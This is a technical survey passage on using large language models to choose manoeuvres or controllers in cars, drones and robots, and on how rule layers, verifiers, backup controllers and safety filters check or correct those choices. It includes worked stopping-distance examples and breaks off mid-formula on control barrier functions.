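# Large language models as high-level action selectors in safety-critical control: how rules and learned reasoning divide the work

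## Levels of control and the place of a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Since about 2022, researchers have used LLMs to choose what a machine should do next, such as whether a car should change lanes, where a damaged drone should land, or which of several controllers should run a chemical process. Conventional control software carries out the choice, for example by turning the wheel or opening a valve, and hand-written rules limit which choices can take effect.

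In control engineering, the *plant* is the physical system being controlled, such as a car, a drone or a reactor. The *low-level controller* is the fast conventional program that turns a goal into steering, thrust, valve or motor commands. A *high-level action* is a discrete choice, such as "change to the left lane" or "land in the field", which the low-level controller carries out. The *action selector* is the component that picks the high-level action, here an LLM or a vision-language model (a similar network that accepts images as well as text). The *rule layer* is all the hand-written logic that restricts, checks, corrects or replaces the selector's choices.

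### How control is layered

Engineers split control by time scale long before language models existed. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, illustrate this with guidance, navigation and control, the scheme used in the Apollo missions. Guidance computes a path from the present position to the goal, navigation estimates where the vehicle is, and control applies the forces that keep it on the path. Control must react to every disturbance, so it runs fast and can use only simple feedback laws. Guidance plans much further ahead and solves a bigger problem, so it issues new commands less often. The two exchange only the planned path, which guidance sends down, and the tracking error (the gap between the planned and the actual position), which control sends back up.

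Autonomous machines usually have decision layers above these. For cars, the survey *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) describes four layers: mission planning, behavioural planning, motion planning and, at the bottom, feedback control of speed and steering. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) has the same three planning layers but calls them route, behaviour and trajectory planning.

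| Layer | What it settles | In a car | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Where to go | The route to an address | Minutes to hours |
| Manoeuvre | What to do about the present situation | Follow, overtake, change lane, yield | Seconds |
| Trajectory | The exact path and speed for the next few seconds | A curve into the left lane | Tenths of a second |
| Actuator | The command to each motor, valve or brake | Steering angle, brake pressure | Milliseconds |

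The boundaries are partly convention. *Dynamic driving task (DDT) (updated)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, follows a division that Michon proposed in 1985. Tactical functions, such as lane choice, gap acceptance and overtaking, run over seconds, while operational functions, such as steering to stay in lane and braking to avoid an emerging hazard, run over milliseconds. A sudden obstacle therefore involves both layers, since braking is operational and changing lane is tactical. On robots the fastest loop is faster still. Matni and colleagues put the feedback on motor controllers at more than 1,000 updates a second.

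They also use a small example to show the drawbacks of layering. A wheeled robot has to visit the middle of a square floor and then its upper right corner. The decision layer divides the floor into a 14 by 14 grid and plans with five actions (up, down, left, right and stay). The trajectory planner treats the chosen cells as waypoints and computes a smooth path through them with model predictive control (MPC). MPC repeatedly optimises a short future trajectory under constraints and executes only its first step. The feedback controller then follows the path.

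Each layer simplifies its problem by ignoring something. The trajectory planner ignores the robot's heading, so it has to keep a margin from the edge as wide as the worst tracking error allowed by the controller below it. In the example, this margin is 0.05 on a floor 2 units wide. The decision layer simplifies further and plans as if the robot could follow any sequence of cells. An LLM that picks manoeuvres works with the same simplification as the decision layer. It can choose "change left" without establishing that the move is physically possible, so another component has to check whether it is.

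### Why designers put the model at the manoeuvre layer

*Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives three reasons for confining the LLM to discrete choices. First, a network that generates text probabilistically is a poor source of numerical, safety-critical control signals, and verifiable controllers already produce them well. Second, a readable choice lets developers and outside auditors trace the car's action back to the model's reasoning. Third, the fast lower-level loop keeps running while the model answers, which reduces the effect of *latency*, the time between asking the model and having a usable answer. The system has five behaviours (keep lane, change left, change right, accelerate, decelerate), each with its own MPC planner.

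*Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026) narrows the vocabulary further, to a short sequence of directives such as LEFT, RIGHT and KEEP plus a driving style that sets the reference speed, on the grounds that any manoeuvre breaks down into such primitives. This is plausible for weaving around obstacles on an open road but less obviously true of reversing out of a blocked lane. Any fixed set of options also limits what even a perfect selector could achieve.

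Latency has been the most visible obstacle. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *ADRD* that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, took 12 to 14 seconds to choose each action for a simulated car, while a decision tree took less than a microsecond. A real car at motorway speed would travel several hundred metres in the time o3-mini took. Newer systems are much faster. The language-based planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) makes 10 decisions a second with written reasoning and 20 without, running on a workstation graphics card. That is fast enough to choose manoeuvres and do much trajectory planning, but still a hundred times slower than a motor loop.

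*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) focuses on two other problems that faster hardware does not solve. Identical prompts can yield different outputs, and formal stability proofs are largely missing for control loops that contain an LLM. Du and Chan therefore favour using the model as a slow supervisor above a fast, certified loop, and they sort published systems by how closely the model touches that loop. When an LLM writes controller code offline, engineers can verify the code before it runs. When a model issues motor commands directly, as Google DeepMind's robot model RT-2 does, essentially no formal guarantee remains. Choosing manoeuvres falls between these cases, because proofs can cover the low-level controller and the rule layer but not whether the choice is wise. Du and Chan regard this as a limit of present theory and leave open that better theory could let LLMs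 into the fast loop.

The arrangement comes from robotics. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a planner for a mobile kitchen robot with a fixed set of skills such as "find a sponge". Google's 540-billion-parameter language model PaLM scored how likely each skill was to be the right next step for an instruction, and a separate value function estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current state. The robot executed the skill with the highest product of the two. Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct and 74% of the executions successful; in a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value function, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory then applied the idea to driving. *Drive Like a Human* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023)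 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to pick manoeuvres in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gave the same model a memory of earlier driving situations. With 40 stored memories, it drove for 30 simulated seconds without a collision in 7 of 10 test scenarios. A driver trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) needed 600,000 training episodes to reach about the same rate.

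The two driving experiments appear to disagree about *zero-shot* decisions, which a model makes without examples of that kind of case or task-specific training. Fu and colleagues report a zero-shot pass rate above 60% for GPT-3.5. Wen and colleagues used the same model and simulator and found that without stored examples it completed no runs, with a median of fewer than 5 safe steps out of 30. The traffic may have differed, and the model's inputs certainly did. Fu and colleagues supplied software tools that checked whether a given action would conflict with a nearby vehicle, whereas Wen and colleagues supplied only positions, speeds and accelerations. Quite possibly the tools did much of the work of choosing safe actions. A zero-shot success rate is hard to interpret without a description of what the surrounding software had already worked out.

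### What rules cover and what they miss

The case for rules is strong because they always give the same output for the same input, and an engineer can find the line that produced an output and change it. Zeng and colleagues list their drawbacks as dependence on expert knowledge, high development cost and poor adaptation to complex traffic. Their own experiment nevertheless favours rules in ordinary driving. They had o3-mini write a decision tree and revise it after simulated crashes, then compared the tree with o3-mini choosing every action live with the help of DiLu's memory. On a four-lane road, the tree averaged 25 seconds without a collision and the live model 23; on a crowded six-lane road, the figures were about 14 and 10. Using a live model would therefore have to be justified by how it handles situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

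Fu and colleagues describe a pickup truck that passes with traffic cones in its bed. A rule that treats cones as a sign of roadworks would make a car brake unnecessarily. A developer can add an exception for cones on vehicles, but the exception must not suppress the response to cones that close off a piece of road, and the next odd case will need another patch. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of two photographs. When the cones were in the truck, the model advised against slowing down. When more cones were scattered on the road around the truck, it advised slowing down and keeping a distance. Two chosen photographs are enough to show that a general-purpose model from 2023 could make this distinction without a rule for it, but not to estimate how often it would get such cases right.

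Engineers call a situation *out-of-distribution* for a system when it is unlike the data they used to build and test that system. A truck full of cones may be absent from a car maker's test data but well covered in the text used to train an LLM, and this breadth of knowledge is the main reason to put an LLM in the control loop. Out-of-distribution is different from *zero-shot*, which describes a decision made without examples. A model can make an everyday lane change zero-shot even though that situation is not out-of-distribution for any system.

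### The safe set, and a car at 30 m/s

Whether a machine can recover from a mistaken choice depends on the state it is in. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) is a tutorial on letting an unproven controller act only while a trusted one can still take over in time. It distinguishes two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no safety constraint. The *safe set*, which is usually smaller, contains the states from which a known controller can keep the machine out of danger indefinitely. The tutorial gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent a crash.

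If C is the safe set and x(t) is the state at time t, then x(t₀) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for every later t, provided that the known controller is acting. The set depends on the controller, and stronger brakes enlarge it. It also depends on the mathematical model of the plant, so the guarantee no longer holds if the road is more slippery than the model assumes.

The following case is a running example. A car travels at v = 30 m/s (108 km/h). A stationary object of a kind that its software does not recognise lies 120 m ahead in its lane. The car can brake at up to a = 6 m/s². The action selector chooses from the five actions of highway-env: LANE_LEFT, LANE_RIGHT, IDLE (keep lane and speed), FASTER and SLOWER. Traffic in the neighbouring lanes is unknown for now.

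Under full braking the speed falls steadily from 30 m/s to zero, which takes v/a = 5 seconds. The average speed during those seconds is v/2 = 15 m/s, so the stopping distance is

d = (v/2) × (v/a) = v²/2a = 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m.

The car is in the safe set with respect to full braking because its stopping distance of 75 m is less than the remaining 120 m. It leaves the safe set once the remaining distance drops below the stopping distance, and at its present speed it travels 30 m every second.

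None of the five actions means "brake hard", however. According to Farama Foundation's *Actions*, part of the simulator's documentation, the actions only change the target lane or target speed of the low-level controllers. Farama Foundation's *Control* gives the default target speeds as 20, 25 and 30 m/s and describes a controller that accelerates or slows the car in proportion to the gap between target and actual speed. From 30 m/s, SLOWER lowers the target to 25 m/s, and a second SLOWER lowers it to 20 m/s, the minimum. FASTER is unavailable at the top speed, and the simulator treats an unavailable action as IDLE. A car given only SLOWER commands would still hit the object, so the 75 m stop has to come from outside these actions, either from the rule layer or from a *backup controller*, the simple trusted controller that takes over when a proposal is refused or missing.

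The calculation also does not determine whether the car should stop, because it gives 75 m for both an empty cardboard box and a block of concrete. If a lorry is following closely, braking hard could be the most dangerous response to the box, whereas the most dangerous response to the concrete would be to drive on.

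## From a description of the scene to a command the controller can execute

### One decision cycle

A decision cycle turns sensor readings into a command that stays in force until the next cycle. In the running example, the car's software measures a speed of 30 m/s and detects an object 120 m ahead. It then has to describe this state to the model in text, images or both. *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) uses a text template that gives each nearby car's lane, whether it is ahead or behind, whether it is faster or slower, and the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the relative speed. For the object ahead, the time to collision is 120/30 = 4 seconds.

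The prompt adds the task, the permitted answers and the output format. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that helps a simulated car when its normal planner finds no acceptable path. The model receives front-camera images, the route direction, the results of earlier attempts and a list of manoeuvres. Software shortens the list beforehand, for example by removing swerves when the car is moving slower than 1 m/s. The model must return up to five manoeuvres from the list, each with a probability and a short reason, in JSON, a machine-readable text format.

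Some designs also predict the outcome of each candidate action. In *Jev with Foresight* (2026), a language-based prediction model forecasts how up to nine vehicles would move over the next two seconds for each action, and ordinary code turns the forecast into a sentence. In one case the passenger was in a hurry, but the system still chose IDLE. The forecast showed a collision if the car moved left, and accelerating would have put it 0.8 seconds from the end of the ramp.

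A parser then extracts the choice and rejects anything outside the menu. Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, measured how often this step fails. If an answer is invalid, their system asks once more before falling back on a conventional controller. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, and very random sampling, 6% of answers were malformed and the system fell back in 9% of steps. At some less random settings, no answers were malformed, but the system still fell back in up to 8% of steps, presumably because well-formed answers broke other rules of the prompt. Newer models do better at formatting. In *AutoAgent0*, all 60 answers were readable, 20 each from Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B.

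Finally, the low-level controller receives the new target lane or speed and pursues it over many control steps. Wang and colleagues kept each decision for five steps. Du and Chan write the general case as

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(t_k)) for every t from t_k until the next answer at t_{k+1},

where u is the command, κ the control law, x the current state and θ the model's latest answer. The controller thus combines a fresh state with an old answer, which itself rests on measurements taken before the model began to respond. If a call fails, the previous answer simply remains in force.

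### Five forms of answer

The form of θ determines how much the controller can still correct. The table applies five common forms to the car and the object ahead.

| Form | Possible answer | Left to the controller | What a wrong answer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete manoeuvre | Change to the left lane | Path, timing and usually speed | Send the car towards an occupied lane |
| Parameterised manoeuvre | Pass on the left, 3 m to the side, at 15 m/s | The curve that fits these numbers | Produce a smooth manoeuvre that the situation does not allow |
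| Ready-made controller | Use the cautious planner | All motion, within that planner's design | Leave an unsuitable planner in charge |
| Weights or limits | Collision risk 9 out of 10, speed 3 | The whole trajectory | Make the optimiser accept too much risk, or leave it without a solution |
| Waypoints | Be at this point in the left lane, facing forward | The motion between points | Ask for a position that the car cannot reach safely |

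### A lane as a constraint: GPT-4 above an MPC

Wang and colleagues used a three-lane, one-way road in highway-env. GPT-4 chose the left, middle or right lane, and a model predictive controller (MPC) calculated the acceleration and steering. The state s = (x, y, v_x, v_y) is the controlled car's position along and across the road and its speed in each direction. The input u consists of acceleration and steering, and f is a model of the car's motion. For every other car j and future step i, a prediction module supplies an interval from a_ij to b_ij along the road, which the researchers assume contains that car's true position.

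Without GPT-4, the MPC looks k steps ahead and minimises

−x_{t+k} + Σ ‖u_{i+1} − u_i‖

subject to

- s_{i+1} = f(s_i, u_i), so the plan obeys the model of the car;
- y_inf ≤ y_i ≤ y_sup, so the car stays on the road;
- |x_i − a_ij| ≥ L and |x_i − b_ij| ≥ L for every car j with Lane(j) = Lane(y_i), so the car keeps a distance L from others in its own lane.

The first term of the objective rewards distance covered, and the second penalises abrupt changes of control. The last constraint is difficult because the cars the plan must avoid depend on Lane(y_i), which is 0, 1 or 2, and the solver is still choosing y_i. The problem therefore has an integer variable at every step, which makes it a mixed-integer nonlinear program, a type that is slow and difficult to solve. Ten future steps and three lanes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lane sequences, although a real car could drive only some of them.

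With GPT-4's answer c, the objective, the car model and the road limits stay the same. The lane conditions become

- Lane(y_i) = c;
- |x_i − a_ij| ≥ L and |x_i − b_ij| ≥ L for every car j with Lane(j) = c.

Since c is a constant, the software can identify the cars that matter before the optimisation starts. This removes the integer variable and leaves only continuous ones. The solver must still choose between staying behind a car and passing ahead of it, because |x_i − a_ij| ≥ L allows both.

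Wang and colleagues report that the original problem was often infeasible, meaning that no plan met all the constraints. Fixing a variable cannot create a solution, so either the solver had missed solutions or the new problem has looser constraints. As printed, its constraints are looser. The distance conditions cover only cars in the chosen lane, so in the running example the answer "left" would remove the object ahead from the optimisation while the car is still driving towards it. The lane equation also cannot hold from the first step of a lane change, when the car is still in its old lane, and the paper does not specify which steps it applies to. If predictions are uncertain and the interval for another car is longer than 2L, the conditions also allow a position in the middle of that interval, though this is a smaller gap.

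The MPC also serves as the *verifier*, which accepts or rejects a proposed action before execution. If the solver finds a plan, the software reports to GPT-4 that the lane is acceptable. Otherwise, the software reports the failure and GPT-4 proposes another lane. A feasible plan is safe only to the extent that the predictions, the car model and the printed constraints are correct.

When no proposed lane works, the car stays in its lane and a failsafe formula sets its acceleration to

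a = −(v_e² − v_l²) / (2(x_l − x_e − ε)).

Here v_e and x_e are the car's speed and position, v_l is the speed of the car in front, x_l is that car's nearest predicted position, and ε is a margin. The formula gives the constant deceleration that brings the speed from v_e down to v_l within the remaining gap. With a margin of 5 m, the required deceleration in the running example is 30²/(2 × 115) = 3.9 m/s², which the brakes can supply. At a distance of 60 m it would be 8.2 m/s², more than the available 6 m/s².

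The formula does not include the car behind. Wang and colleagues call this optimistic, but argue that followers rarely close in because their own car usually drives faster than the others. They add that a more conservative version could include the following car. Leaving it out is reasonable in their simulator, where the other cars adjust their speed by a standard car-following model, but not for the lorry close behind in the running example.

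Wang and colleagues compared this GPT-4 system with DriveLikeAHuman, the published code of Fu and colleagues, in five episodes of 300 control steps each. Their system made more than 300 LLM decisions over the 1,500 steps without a collision. DriveLikeAHuman crashed in four episodes, at around steps 30 to 50, and an error in calling the model spoiled the fifth. The GPT-4 system averaged 34.3 m/s with a latency of 1.7 seconds. DriveLikeAHuman, which queried its model at every step and had it write out long reasoning, averaged 31.9 m/s with a latency of 55.5 seconds. They consider both latencies unrealistic for real driving.

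They blame the crashes on the baseline's simple low-level controller and on a safety rule that ignored vehicle dynamics. That is plausible, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about GPT-4's judgement, because the two systems differed in controller, safety check and prompting. It would have been more informative to test the same MPC with lanes chosen by a simple rule, such as taking the lane with the largest gap. Five episodes is also a very small sample.

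A second experiment supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 had to change lanes in stages. It could stay in lane, move halfway across to test how the car behind reacted, and then finish or abandon the change. Software checked that each transition was legal. Over 17 episodes, the full system completed every lane change without a collision, whereas DriveLikeAHuman collided in 47% of episodes and succeeded in 41%. Without the failsafe, Wang and colleagues' system collided in 23% of episodes. Without the module that corrected GPT-4's rule violations, it had no collisions and succeeded in 92%. (The 23% and 92% figures are consistent with 13 episodes rather than 17.) The hand-written failsafe therefore prevented collisions that GPT-4's choices would otherwise have led to.

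### Manoeuvres with adjustable numbers

A plain lane command cannot express "reverse a little and then go round". *AutoAgent0* uses 15 parameterised manoeuvres, including creeping forward at 0.5 to 2 m/s, reversing with the wheels turned, a three-point turn, and borrowing the neighbouring lane to pass an obstacle. The vision-language model picks the manoeuvre and may suggest a speed. Software then computes trajectories for different parameter values and discards any trajectory that fails a rule-based check.

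The experiments ran on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with unusual obstacles and events. Unlike Wang and colleagues' comparison, they measure the value of the menu and the value of the choice separately. The table gives results with Opus 5. Each row from the third onward adds to the system, but the last two rows are alternatives to each other.

| What happens when the normal planner has no acceptable path | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
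|---|---|---|
| The car brakes | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Software picks a manoeuvre at random | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Opus 5 picks the manoeuvre | 77.0% | 0.125 |
| Software also searches for good parameters | 77.3% | 0.200 |
| Up to three attempts, without feedback | 77.3% | 0.125 |
| Up to three attempts, with reasons for rejection | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Having more manoeuvres helped only when something chose sensibly among them. Opus 5 gained four percentage points over random choice, and feedback on rejected proposals added another six over retrying without it. Tuning the parameters contributed almost nothing to success, which suggests that it cannot make up for choosing the wrong manoeuvre. However, every version that moved the car had at least twice as many collisions as braking. GPT-6 Astra matched Opus 5's success rate with slightly fewer collisions (0.125 per route), while Qwen3.5-9B reached 80.5%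 success with 0.210 collisions per route. The median response took between 4 and 9 seconds, depending on the model, and the simulator was paused during recovery requests. The results therefore measure the quality of the choices but not whether they would arrive in time on a real road.

A language model can give the same form of answer for a drone, selecting a flight manoeuvre from a small verified library and listing the obstacles to avoid, while an MPC plans the path. In simulated flights without the MPC, a drone touched an obstacle that the model had correctly listed. Listing a hazard affects the motion only if some part of the controller turns it into a constraint.

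### Choosing among ready-made controllers

A designer can also let the model choose which complete controller runs. In *LLM-Driven Scenario-Aware Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the model only chooses between an aggressive and a conservative planner and recommends accelerating, keeping speed or slowing down. *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* has the LLM write a short program that schedules its five MPC planners. A passenger's remark such as "I feel unsafe" might become a left lane change, then acceleration, then lane keeping. The program sets conditions for each switch, such as a gap of more than 20 metres. Ordinary software monitors these conditions in real time, so the whole sequence needs only one call to the model.

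The test paired 1,050 instructions with scenes in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded urban traffic. With DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in late 2024, the system carried out 84% of instructions and avoided collisions in 99% of scenes. An extended version of DiLu, which queried the same model repeatedly during the drive, carried out 51% of instructions and avoided collisions in 92% of scenes. It sometimes failed to account for its earlier actions and made redundant lane changes. A third method, in which the LLM rewrote the objective of a learned trajectory generator, carried out 28% of instructions. Added delay gradually reduced the number of instructions completed, but safety scores remained stable.

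The paper attributes this safety to the planners, since every movement comes from a planner with its own safety constraints. Its results only partly support this. When the researchers ran each planner alone, the deceleration planner avoided collisions in 99% of scenes, but the acceleration planner did so in only 57%. Choosing the wrong planner can therefore still cause a crash, and the timing of each switch matters to safety as well as to the passenger.

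Heating is a more forgiving setting. Demirel and colleagues simulated a house with a heat pump and trained four controllers by reinforcement learning. Every five minutes, each controller proposed a heating or cooling power, and an LLM either selected one proposal or blended two in a weighted average. The reward combined comfort and electricity cost. Over ten simulated days, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) averaged a reward of 232.7 when selecting and 228.9 when blending, while the best single controller, trained with PPO, averaged 221.4. Selecting therefore beat the best controller by 5.1%, with an average gain on matched days of 11.4 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 18.4).

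Smaller models did worse. When selecting actions, Mistral-7B scored 208.4 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 204.5, both below PPO alone, and blending did not raise either above PPO's score. Average latency was 1.0 to 3.3 seconds, which hardly matters when decisions are five minutes apart.

It is unclear how much judgement the task required, because the prompt already listed the reward each proposal would earn in the next step. A one-line rule could have picked the proposal with the highest reward, but the study does not compare GPT-4.1 with such a rule. GPT-4.1's advantage over PPO may therefore come largely from having four controllers and a forecast of their rewards.

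### Weights and limits for an optimiser

The model can also leave the choice of motion entirely to an optimiser and change only what the optimiser values. Sha, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *LanguageMPC*, connected GPT-3.5 to an MPC that minimises

C = C_track + C_action + C_safety,

where the terms penalise departure from a reference path, unwanted or jerky control, and unsuitable distances to other vehicles. GPT-3.5 influences the cost in three ways. It marks which vehicles are relevant, selects weights from a prepared pool, and picks a range of acceleration and steering. The midpoint Â of that range enters the action cost as (A − Â)ᵀW(A − Â), which grows as the actual command A moves away from Â. "Slow down" is then a preference that the MPC can override if the other costs are high enough.

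This softness protects the car against some wrong answers but weakens other protections, because safety is also only a cost, w Σ(d_i − d̂_i)², where d_i is the distance to vehicle i and d̂_i is the desired distance. GPT-3.5 also selects the weight w. As printed, the formula penalises being too far away as much as being too close. Wrongly leaving a vehicle unmarked is worse, because the software sets that vehicle's data to zero and the optimiser cannot recover it.

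Sha and colleagues tested 25 difficult scenes in each of five kinds of situation. Their system collided in 3 of the 125 scenes, compared with 13 for the same MPC with fixed weights and 25 to 31 for four driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. All 3 collisions happened when a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead, the situation closest to the running example. At junctions without traffic lights, changing the weights and the preferred action reduced collisions from 2 to 0, while predicting paths and marking relevant vehicles left them at 2. The benefit there came mainly from making the MPC more cautious, and the car took 42 seconds to cross instead of 31.

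In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026), an LLM can change only part of the safety cost. The planner samples many possible control sequences and averages them, giving more weight to those with a low cost. The LLM sets a reference speed and rates six cost terms from 1 to 10, including an ordinary penalty on collision risk. It cannot change a second, very large penalty that applies when the probability of collision exceeds a threshold. The passenger has to approve a plain-language description of any change before it takes effect.

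Approval can catch a misunderstood request but not a rating with unintended side effects. The software divides each rating by the average of all six, so only their proportions matter. Suppose all six are 5 and the LLM raises speed tracking to 10 for a passenger in a hurry. The average rises to 5.83, and the ordinary collision penalty falls by 14% even though the LLM did not change its rating. The fixed penalty limits the effect of this drop.

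The model can adjust limits as well as weights. The controller in *Before Parc Fermé* (2026) lets an LLM set speed bounds and the width of a safety margin along a race track. Too wide a margin may leave the optimiser with no solution, while one that is too narrow removes protection without a visible error.

Numerical answers have one theoretical advantage. Du and Chan show that if the command changes smoothly with θ, an error δ in the answer changes the command by at most a constant times the size of δ, so engineers can treat a wrong answer as a bounded disturbance. The condition is plausible for small changes in weights, although an optimiser may jump from passing on the left to passing on the right. The argument helps little when the answer is a lane, because choosing the wrong lane is not a small error.

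### Waypoints

Waypoints give the model more control over geometry. In *From Semantic Decisions to Feasible Trajectories* (Yao, Luo and Xue, 2026), an LLM plans how to park in a tight space by choosing a few intermediate positions, the car's heading at each, and whether the car should drive forward or in reverse to reach it. An optimiser then computes the motion between these positions, keeping within the car's steering limits and maintaining a required clearance from obstacles.

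The positions are approximate, so the optimiser may end a segment near an intermediate point instead of on it. The optimiser has more freedom where there is more space around the car, but the final parking position is fixed. The collision constraints apply regardless of what the LLM proposed. If the optimiser fails, or a separate check of the car's full outline finds a problem, another LLM call summarises the failure and the original reason for the failed segment. The planner has three attempts in all. A bad waypoint therefore usually delays the parking or leaves the car unparked. In simulation, Yao and colleagues' system succeeded more often than the other planners they tested and needed fewer gear changes than a conventional combination of search and optimisation.

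This protection depends on a controller that must use the waypoint. An optimiser has the waypoint in its equations, but a neural network trained to execute plans may learn to ignore it. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) examines robots whose learned executor receives the camera images and the original instruction along with each waypoint. If every training situation has only one sensible endpoint, the executor can infer the movement from the images and instruction alone. To test whether the executor uses the waypoint, the researchers alter it and compare the change in action with the executor's ordinary random variation. If the action hardly changes, correcting the plan will not correct the robot's movement, and the robot may not follow a waypoint that has passed a check.

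## How rules check, correct or replace a proposal

The rule layer can remove options before the model chooses, accept or reject its choice, change the resulting command only as much as needed to make it safe, or transfer control of the plant to a backup controller. Most systems combine several of these. All of them need some measure of how close the plant is to a state from which it cannot recover.

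### A safety margin for the car

In the running example, a convenient measure is the remaining distance minus the stopping distance:

h = distance − v²/(2 × 6).

The car is in the safe set as long as h is at least zero. Suppose each action lasts one second, FASTER accelerates the car at 2 m/s², and SLOWER brakes moderately, at 3 m/s². Unlike highway-env's default car, this one can exceed 30 m/s.

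| Actions so far | Distance left | Speed | Stopping distance | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 m | 30 m/s | 75 m | 45 m |
| IDLE | 90 m | 30 m/s | 75 m | 15 m |
| FASTER | 89 m | 32 m/s | 85 m | 4 m |
| FASTER, then FASTER | 56 m | 34 m/s | 96 m | −40 m |
| FASTER, then IDLE | 57 m | 32 m/s | 85 m | −28 m |
| FASTER, then SLOWER | 58.5 m | 29 m/s | 70 m | −12 m |

The rule layer can allow one FASTER action, which leaves about 4 m of margin. This action reduces the margin by 41 m, although the car travels only 31 m, because the stopping distance also grows. After that, the rule layer must reject a second FASTER, IDLE and even SLOWER, because only almost full braking still avoids the object.

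### Removing options beforehand

The software can calculate h for every action before it writes the prompt, and offer the model only those that leave h at zero or above. At the start, both FASTER and IDLE qualify. The lane changes depend on traffic that the example doesn't specify, so a cautious rule would remove them. One second after a FASTER action, no options remain, so the software needs a backup controller.

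Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review of how systems can limit their reliance on an LLM, call the set of permitted choices the model's "latitude". They require that something other than the LLM enforce the restriction. A parser that discards FASTER would satisfy this requirement, but forbidding FASTER in the prompt would not. They add that evidence about choices excluded for safety has to come from outside normal operation, for example from simulation. If the margin were far too strict, the car would drive slowly and never crash, and no one could tell from its driving record that the forbidden actions had been safe.

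### Accepting or rejecting a proposal

A verifier makes the same calculation after the model has made its proposal, as the MPC of Wang and colleagues did when it rejected lanes for which it found no plan. A verifier can also check proposals that don't come from a finite menu, such as a series of speeds and turning rates. If the plant's motion is uncertain, the verifier must compute a *reachable set* after each proposed command instead of a single predicted position. This set contains every state the plant could be in, given the assumed errors and disturbances. A plan passes if none of its reachable sets touches an obstacle.

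In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) computed such sets without an engineer's model of the robot. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) received the robot's position, its distance-sensor readings and the goal, and proposed commands for the next three to five steps, which then went to the safety layer.

1. It started from a small box around the robot's current position.
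2. For each planned command, it fitted a local linear model to 600 steps of driving recorded earlier in an empty environment. It enlarged the predicted set to cover sensor and process noise, the misfit of the linear model, and states between the recorded ones.
3. If a set touched an obstacle, it shifted the commands in the direction that reduced the overlap.
4. If it found no safe version within one time step, the robot continued with its previous safe plan. Every accepted plan ends in a stop, so this fallback always exists.

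One step of the analysis took from 0.04 seconds, with three obstacles and a three-step plan, to 0.22 seconds, with five obstacles and a ten-step plan. A simulated TurtleBot3 had no collisions in these settings, and a small physical car also reached its target without colliding. Hafez and colleagues do not report how many runs they made, so the formal argument is stronger evidence than the collision count.

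That argument holds only if the obstacles are static, the robot senses them completely and immediately, noise stays within a known bound, and there is a limit on how sharply the robot's motion can change with its state and command. This limit is estimated from the recorded data, which include only the changes that occurred during recording. A robot that later drives onto a slippery floor may therefore leave its calculated reachable set.

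A verifier can also examine what a command means before any motion is planned. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh et al., 2026) presents SafeGate, a gate for household robots. An LLM first fills in a 12-cell grid, listing physical, psychological and operational hazards and dangerous after-effects for each of the task, the surroundings and the person served. The system then matches each hazard against a library of templates written by people. Fixed rules reject the command if a severe hazard is unpreventable, defer to a human if a hazard has no template or critical information is missing, and otherwise authorise the command.

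For an authorised command, the software compiles the matched templates into a *task safety contract*. The contract contains invariants that must hold in every state, guards that must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions that stop the robot at once. A constraint solver checks the plan against the contract before execution, and a monitor checks it again during execution.

SafeGate, using hazard lists from GPT-4o, authorised none of 100 unsafe commands and 77 of 83 safe ones. SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check plans against constraints, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. Part of the difference comes from commands that leave out information needed to judge their safety. For example, "Bring the bottle to the person" breaks no written constraint, even though the bottle might contain bleach.

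SafeGate's zero was nevertheless measured in tests, not proven. The decision rules are deterministic, but they operate on a hazard list written by an LLM, and they authorise by default. If the LLM overlooks a hazard, no rule fires and no contract term covers it. The results for ambiguous commands suggest that this matters. The correct response to these commands in the benchmark is to ask for clarification, which SafeGate did for only 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o on its own.

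### Correcting a command as little as possible

A *safety filter* leaves a safe command alone and changes an unsafe one only as far as necessary. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, which is a margin h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Write the plant's motion as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the command. The filter then requires

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −γh(x).

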